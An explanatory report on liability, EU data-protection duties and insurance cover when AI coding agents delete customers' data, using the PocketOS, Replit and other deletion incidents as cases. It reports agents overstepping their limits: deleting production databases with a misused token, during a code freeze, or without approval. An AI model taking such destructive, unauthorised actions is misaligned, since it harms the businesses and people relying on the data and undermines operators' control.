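The section lets a defendant blame "any other person or entity". An AI system is neither, so a jury that divides the fault should have to assign all of it to people and companies, and none to Claude.

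Dividing the fault may still not save the operator much. California generally lets someone with a financial loss collect the whole amount from any one of the negligent defendants, who must then recover the others' shares. Suppose the practices win a negligence claim for $90,000, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the dental software firm and 40% to its vendors. The practices can collect all $90,000 from the firm, which can then recover at most $3,960 of the vendors' $36,000 share if the caps hold.

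### Suing the tool maker or host directly

A customer could instead sue the companies that supplied the operator. These companies usually have more money, and their liability caps do not bind a customer who never agreed to them. But without a contract, the customer must normally rely on negligence, and the economic loss rule would probably block a claim for missed appointments and extra wages.

The practices could argue, as PocketOS might, that the deletion damaged their property, but they would also have to show that the records belonged to them and not to the operator, and that the vendor owed a duty to them in particular. Railway knows that its customers run services for other businesses, but not which ones. Anthropic's connection to the practices is even more remote. Even if a claim succeeded, the operator could have to reimburse the vendor under the indemnities in their contract.

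### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under European product liability law, someone harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this to software, whether it runs on the user's computer or over the internet, and treats companies that supply AI systems as manufacturers. It provides compensation for destroyed data, including the cost of restoring it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and the new rules cover only products that reach the EU market or enter use after that date.

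Several of the rules would suit a claim over a coding agent:

- When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. Anysphere can foresee that its users' machines hold tokens for hosts like Railway.
- A claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a technical point may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.
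- A manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because somebody else's mistake contributed, so Anysphere could not reduce it by blaming the operator's forgotten token.
- No contract can cap or exclude the liability.
- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which could bring in the developer of the model.

However, only natural persons can claim, not companies, and compensation for data is limited to data "not used for professional purposes". The second limit also excludes the self-employed, and it is stricter than the rule for physical property, which excludes only property used exclusively for work. A dentist who uses one laptop for work and family photos can therefore claim if a defective product destroys the laptop, but not if it deletes a file used both at work and at home. According to the directive's introduction,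 the limit on data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

| Who suffers the loss | What they lose | Can they claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A car rental company | Its bookings | No, because it is a company and used the data for business |
| A self-employed dentist | An appointment calendar | No, because the data was used for work |
| A traveller whose booking disappeared | The extra cost of another car | Probably not, because the rental firm used the record for business |
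| A dental patient | Health, after a lost allergy record leads to the wrong drug | Possibly, because personal injury is covered |
| A hobbyist | Family photos that an agent deleted | Yes, if the agent was defective and recovery costs money |

PocketOS's rental firms would therefore have had no claim even if the deletion had happened in Europe a year later. Of the deletions described earlier, the directive best fits the one in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's personal project, assuming the project had no professional use. Even then, the developer might have little to claim, because someone who can restore data from a backup at no cost has not necessarily suffered a material loss.

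The directive could leave a small operator worse off. The dental software firm would be the manufacturer if a defect in its own product led to the patient's injury described in the table. It would be liable even if it was not at fault, and the cap in its terms would not apply. The directive's one concession to small software companies is that a bigger manufacturer building their software into its product can agree not to pass its costs back to them. The small companies remain liable to the injured person.

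It is also unclear when a tool that changes every few weeks becomes a new product. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new but an ordinary update as part of the old one. Renaming Cursor nine days before the deadline did not make it a new product, though a later change to how the agent decides what to run might. The new name could also affect who is liable, because a company that puts its name on a product can count as its manufacturer. If the Grok Build name presents SpaceX as the maker, an injured person may be able to claim from SpaceX as well as Anysphere.

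### When a deletion is a personal data breach

Bookings contain names, contact details and travel dates, so in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people they describe. The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes accidental destruction and loss as well as leaks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, calls destruction or loss an "availability breach" in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). It also counts a temporary loss of access, except during planned maintenance, so a deletion that the host reverses two days later is still a breach.

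Each company's duties depend on its role. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the PocketOS deletion had affected European rental firms, each firm would have been a controller, PocketOS its processor, and Railway a further processor working for PocketOS.

PocketOS would have had to tell every affected rental firm without undue delay, and without waiting to work out how serious the deletion was. Each firm would have had to assess the risk to the people in its records. Unless a risk was unlikely, the firm would have had to notify its data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk was high, it would also have had to tell the people themselves. A processor can notify the authority for its customers with their authorisation, which would make sense for 40 small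 practices with the same problem, but each practice would remain legally responsible.

Whether a firm must notify anyone of a data loss depends partly on how quickly it recovers the data. According to RPC's *EDPB guidelines on personal data breach notifications*, a firm that restores everything from backups in good time may only need to keep an internal record. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* describes an EDPB example in which a company hit by ransomware restored its data within a few hours and did not have to notify anyone. The type of data also matters. A media company that cannot send newsletters for several hours need not notify anyone, but a hospital whose medical records are unavailable for 30 hours must notify both the authority and its patients.

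Rental firms fall between these examples. If they had learned of the deletion at nine on Saturday morning, they would have had until nine on Tuesday to notify the authority. On Saturday the loss looked permanent, but by Sunday the data was back. A firm that waited until Monday to decide could reasonably have concluded that little risk remained, but one that expected a permanent loss would have been wise to notify early and send an update later. Dental practices would have less room for doubt, because a missing health record can affect treatment.

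All of them would have had to record the breach, and the EDPB recommends that a controller that decides not to notify also record its reasons. They would need to check what the agent had read as well as what it had deleted. If it opened customers' records and sent them to an AI provider without permission, that may also have been a confidentiality breach, which restoring a backup cannot undo.

Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. An authority can also examine the company's security, even if the breach did not require notification. The GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk, including the ability to restore data promptly. An operator whose only usable copy is three months old would find it hard to show that it met this requirement.

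These rules may soon become less strict. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, backed a proposal to require organisations to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Under the proposal, most rental firms in this position would probably not have to notify the authority. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun as of late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

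### Compensation for the people in the records

The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation when a company harms them by violating it. This right belongs to the travellers and patients named in the records, so a rental company can't use it to recover its own lost profits. A traveller who had to hire a more expensive car could claim the difference from the rental company. The traveller could also claim from PocketOS if it had failed in its duties as a processor, for example by neglecting security. A liability cap in PocketOS's contract with the rental company would not bind the traveller, who never signed it.

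A breach does not by itself prove that a company violated the GDPR, because good security can fail. But the company must show that its security was appropriate, as the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-340/21 after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority. An operator would therefore have to justify both the token and the backups.

People can also claim for distress and other non-financial harm, but they have to prove it. According to Clyde & Co's *Loss of control over personal data* (2025), the CJEU's judgments treat loss of control over data as a possible cause of such harm, not as harm in itself. The judgments it discusses concern data that reached the wrong people. A traveller whose booking disappeared for two days has less reason to fear that strangers will misuse their data, so a claim for distress would probably be weak unless the lost booking had ruined something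 important.

Individual claims would mostly be small, but an operator holds records on many more people than it has customers. If each of the 40 dental practices had 3,000 patients, the firm would hold records on 120,000 people. If just 1% of them each proved a loss of €100, their claims would total €120,000, more than the practices are asking for.

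## Insurance for damage done by coding agents

Insurance could cover much of what an operator owes its customers but cannot recover from its vendors. In the earlier example, that amount was at least $86,040 for the dental software firm. Whether an insurer would pay depends on how the policy defines a covered event, and insurers wrote most policies with hackers or human mistakes in mind. It is not publicly known whether PocketOS had any insurance.

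A small American software firm may hold three relevant policies. General liability insurance covers claims for injuries and damaged property. Cyber insurance covers security incidents, including some of the firm's own costs. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers claims from customers who lost money because the firm did its work badly. If the firm's own agent deletes data with valid credentials, the likely results are:

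| Policy | Customers' claims for lost business | The firm's cost of restoring data |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered |
| Cyber | Possibly covered | Often not covered without an intruder |
| Tech E&O | Probably covered, unless the policy excludes AI | Covered only if the policy includes cyber cover |

### General liability and the 2026 AI exclusions

Under the standard American general liability form, electronic data is not tangible property, and claims over lost or corrupted data are separately excluded. The policy would therefore not cover a dental practice's claim for appointments missed because its data was lost. The data exclusion has an exception for bodily injury, so the insurer might still cover a claim by a patient who received the wrong drug after an allergy record disappeared.

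New AI exclusions could remove even that. ISO, which drafts the standard forms, introduced three in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, a definition that easily fits a coding agent. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

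Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions. An executive who helped write them did not know how many insurers had done so, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusions change little for most deletions, because general liability insurance would not have paid for the loss anyway.

### Whether cyber insurance needs an intruder

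Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses PocketOS as an example to argue that cyber policies assume an intruder, so they may not cover damage done by an agent with valid credentials. That description fits only some parts of a cyber policy.

The argument for coverage is strongest for data recovery. According to Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, the insurer pays to recover data only after a security breach, meaning that computer security failed to prevent something such as the use of a system "in an unauthorized manner". PocketOS could argue that the agent did this when it used a token meant for domains to delete a volume. Beazley could answer that no security measure failed, since the token was valid and Railway's API accepted it.

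PocketOS would also have trouble claiming recovery costs, because Beazley covers them only for data on computers that the customer operates and owns or leases, and the database was on Railway's computers. The data must also be backed up regularly. Even when a claim succeeds, Beazley pays for the work of restoring data but not for the value of data that can't be restored.

Some policies cover lost income even when there was no intruder. Beazley covers "system failure", meaning an unplanned interruption of the customer's own systems, and offers separate cover for interruptions at a supplier. Neither type of cover fits the PocketOS case well, because Railway's systems were running normally while PocketOS's records were missing.

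Insurance is more likely to cover customers' claims against the firm. Beazley's definition of a data breach includes the "loss" of other people's information in the firm's care, and for liability claims Beazley also counts computers that a host runs for the firm. Under a sample small-business policy from Chubb, the incident response fund can similarly pay when the firm fails to store or protect certain information properly. An insurer might argue that "loss" covers data that has gone missing, as on a stolen laptop, but not data that an agent erased. Courts usually read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, so the firm would have a reasonable chance of winning.

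### Why tech E&O is the best match

Corvus's Smart Tech E&O (technology errors and omissions) policy covers claims over an "act, error, omission, neglect" or unintentional breach of contract by the insured while it provides technology services. Tech E&O coverage does not depend on how anyone got into a computer. The insured is the firm, not the agent, and customers would accuse the firm of leaving a powerful token on a laptop or failing to keep a backup.

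Corvus's policy can also include cyber cover, with broader triggers than Beazley's. These include the accidental loss of personal information and a system failure caused directly by an administrative error. An employee or senior manager must have made the error, and employees must be natural persons, so a mistake by Claude alone would not count. To claim for a system failure on this basis, the firm would have to show that a human mistake, such as approving the command, directly caused it.

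Corvus does not cover refunded fees or discounts offered to customers, so the firm bears those costs. It also requires written consent before the firm spends money on restoring data, which could be hard to get outside working hours. Customers must make their claims while the policy is in force. Exclusions elsewhere in a policy can remove cover that its definitions seem to give.

Suppose the dental software firm has $1 million of tech E&O cover and pays the first $5,000 of any claim itself. If the practices prove their $90,000 claim and no exclusion applies, the insurer pays $85,000. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the firm's right to sue its vendors, but the caps on the vendors' liability still apply, so the insurer could recover at most $3,960.

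One added clause could leave the firm to pay for all the damage. Berkley, an American insurer, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including E&O. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), it excludes loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. Its definition of AI covers systems whose decisions can influence "virtual environments", which describes a coding agent well. Read literally, the exclusion could also apply to an ordinary bug in code that an AI helped to write. This kind of clause is therefore a greater risk to a small software firm than ISO's.

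Many policies do not mention AI. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC insures AI agents, so it benefits if firms distrust their existing policies. Its finding is still plausible, because specialised AI policies are new and few firms are likely to have one.

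### Policies sold for AI failures

The closest match for a small operator is a policy that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced in November 2026 for small and medium-sized American businesses. It covers an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope or acting without required approval (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). The PocketOS deletion seems to fit that description. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

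In its published details, Bacudo lists cover for investigating an incident, correcting AI output and recovering from misdirected transactions, but not for restoring a deleted database. The customer claims it lists involve discrimination, intellectual property, bodily injury and property damage. A dental practice's claim for missed appointments would fit none of these unless the policy treats data as property. Cowbell's three example claims involve payments, price quotes and tax returns. The full policies may be broader, so a buyer should ask whether they cover deleted customer data.

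Other sellers publish limits far above what the dental firm would need:

| Seller | Highest published limit | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | Not published | A separate policy for firms that use AI agents |
| Corgi | Not published | Optional AI cover added to tech E&O |
| Armilla | $25 million | A separate AI liability policy |
| AIUC | $50 million | Cover tied to certification of the agent |
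| Munich Re | $50 million | Cover for errors by AI models |

The details about Munich Re come from Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, those about AIUC from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), and the rest from Corgi (2026) and Armilla AI (2026). Premiums for separate AI policies start at a few hundred dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, but a policy at that price may have a low coverage limit.

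These offers need careful reading. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the pairings whose cover was addressed in public materials, 52.7% were described as covered. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, so they treat this figure as an upper bound and warn that it does not predict what an insurer would pay.

### A deposit that pays when an agent breaks a promise

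Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University propose avoiding the argument over policy wording altogether. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe a system in which the company that provides an agent sets money aside and a program determines whether to pay it out:

1. The provider registers a promise, such as "the assistant will email only people on this list". The promise has a rule that software can check, a list of settings and a fixed payout. The provider deposits money for payouts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter.
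2. While the agent works, software records each tool it uses, the inputs, the reported result and any permission the user gave. The provider keeps this record. The user receives a signed digital fingerprint after each entry, which would expose later changes.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a deposit to discourage false ones. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier.
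4. The verifier runs the rule on the record. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the deposit back. If not, the provider keeps the deposit. A provider that withholds or alters the record loses.

This arrangement is closer to a performance bond than to insurance, despite its name, because nobody pays a premium and the payout is the same whether the user lost one file or an entire business.

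One example rule requires permission before any action that the provider has declared destructive. Hua and colleagues apply it to Replit, whose agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. If Replit had declared the database tool destructive and recorded its use, the missing permission would have proved the breach. The verifier would not have needed to interpret Lemkin's instructions or trust the agent's explanation. But the rule would have worked this way only if Replit had listed the tool beforehand and the agent had used it instead of typing a command in a general terminal.

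Terminal commands are hard to check because the record contains only their text and output, not everything they did. A short command can start a script that deletes thousands of files. Hua and colleagues cite a case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol filled in a folder name incorrectly and erased a user's home directory. A promise can require the user to approve the exact command, but the verifier can't tell which files the command would delete or whether the user meant to approve deleting them.

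The system was tested on three benchmarks, none of which involved coding. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after the researchers made two of the benchmarks record more information. Detection was much lower in runs without an attacker. The system caught 93% of the 427 runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent. In the other 282, where agents broke rules while doing office or customer-service tasks, it caught 18% at first and 59% with the additional information. It also raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a violation.

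### What the proposal would have done for PocketOS

The agent at PocketOS sent its deletion request from the terminal with curl. Under a promise that every terminal command needs the user's approval, Anysphere would have owed the payout if nobody had approved the command, but nothing if somebody had clicked "Run", even though the database was gone. If PocketOS had chosen Cursor's Run Everything setting, the result would have depended on whether the promise counted that setting as approval. Anysphere would surely write the promise to count it, since it would otherwise breach the promise whenever the setting worked as intended.

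Anysphere could instead promise that its agent would never send a command containing "volumeDelete". That promise would have covered this request, but Anysphere would need a similar rule for every host, and an agent could still put the request inside a script. The verifier also could not have told from the volume's identifier whether the volume belonged to production or staging. A separate deletion tool that recorded the environment would solve this, but the tool maker and the host would have to design it together.

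Only Anysphere would have paid, because the missing undo in Railway's API did not breach the agent's commitments. The record might have been worth more to PocketOS than the money, because it would have shown whether anyone approved the request.

Hua and colleagues do not work out how large the payouts or deposits should be. For the tool maker in the earlier example, whose agent makes about a hundred destructive attempts a day, paying $1,000 per attempt would cost $36.5 million a year, and paying $90,000 would cost about $3.3 billion. Large payouts would also attract fraud, because a user could provoke the agent into deleting a worthless test database. Hua and colleagues intend such claims to be paid, on the principle that an agent should follow its rules whatever the user tells it.

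### Whether insurers could require narrow tokens and separate backups

An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that takes too many risks. After a wave of ransomware attacks, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, as a condition of cover. Insurers could similarly require a small firm to keep a backup with another company, test it, and remove old tokens from developers' machines. If the firm does none of this, vendors' contracts mostly leave it to bear the consequences.

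Cowbell already considers how a firm monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply. AIUC bases its prices on how safe the system is, according to Fortune (2025). For a voice agent made by ElevenLabs, certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). But testing the agent does not show whether a customer has left an access token on a laptop. Leung and colleagues found that public products do not appear to price the risk created when a customer configures an agent with the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

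A backup condition would be fairly easy to check, because the firm could send proof of a recent test restore. A condition on tokens would be harder to check, because a premium of a few hundred dollars won't pay for someone to search every developer's computer. The insurer would have to rely on the firm's answers, and the firm can lose its cover if an answer is wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

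A firm also cannot meet an insurer's condition if its host does not support it. In April 2026, Railway offered no token limited to managing domains, so if insurers had required one, PocketOS would have had to move to another host or go without cover. That would have been hard on a small firm, but if many customers had faced the same choice, Railway would have had a strong reason to offer such tokens.

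### Setting a price with little data

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few of those involve coding agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that traditional models will work poorly because the technology changes quickly. Insurers also cannot calculate a failure rate from public incident records.

The uncertainty greatly affects the price. If the dental software firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $90,000 loss, the expected annual cost is $90, but if the chance is 1 in 50, the expected cost is $1,800. An insurer that cannot tell which figure is right will charge for the worse case, set a low limit or exclude the risk.

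If the insurer requires a separate backup, a bad guess about how often agents fail matters much less. If a tested copy from the previous night reduces the loss to $5,000, the expected cost is between $5 and $100. The insurer can also know what a backup does without knowing the failure rate. Insurers therefore have good reason to start with modest policies that have strict backup conditions, and to adjust the price as claims arrive.

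Backups help less with the risk that many firms suffer losses at once. If an update to a popular coding tool broke its approval prompts, thousands of customers could lose data in the same week. An Aon executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers exclude such events, so a firm with a good record and an otherwise suitable policy could be uninsured because too many other firms had the same accident.
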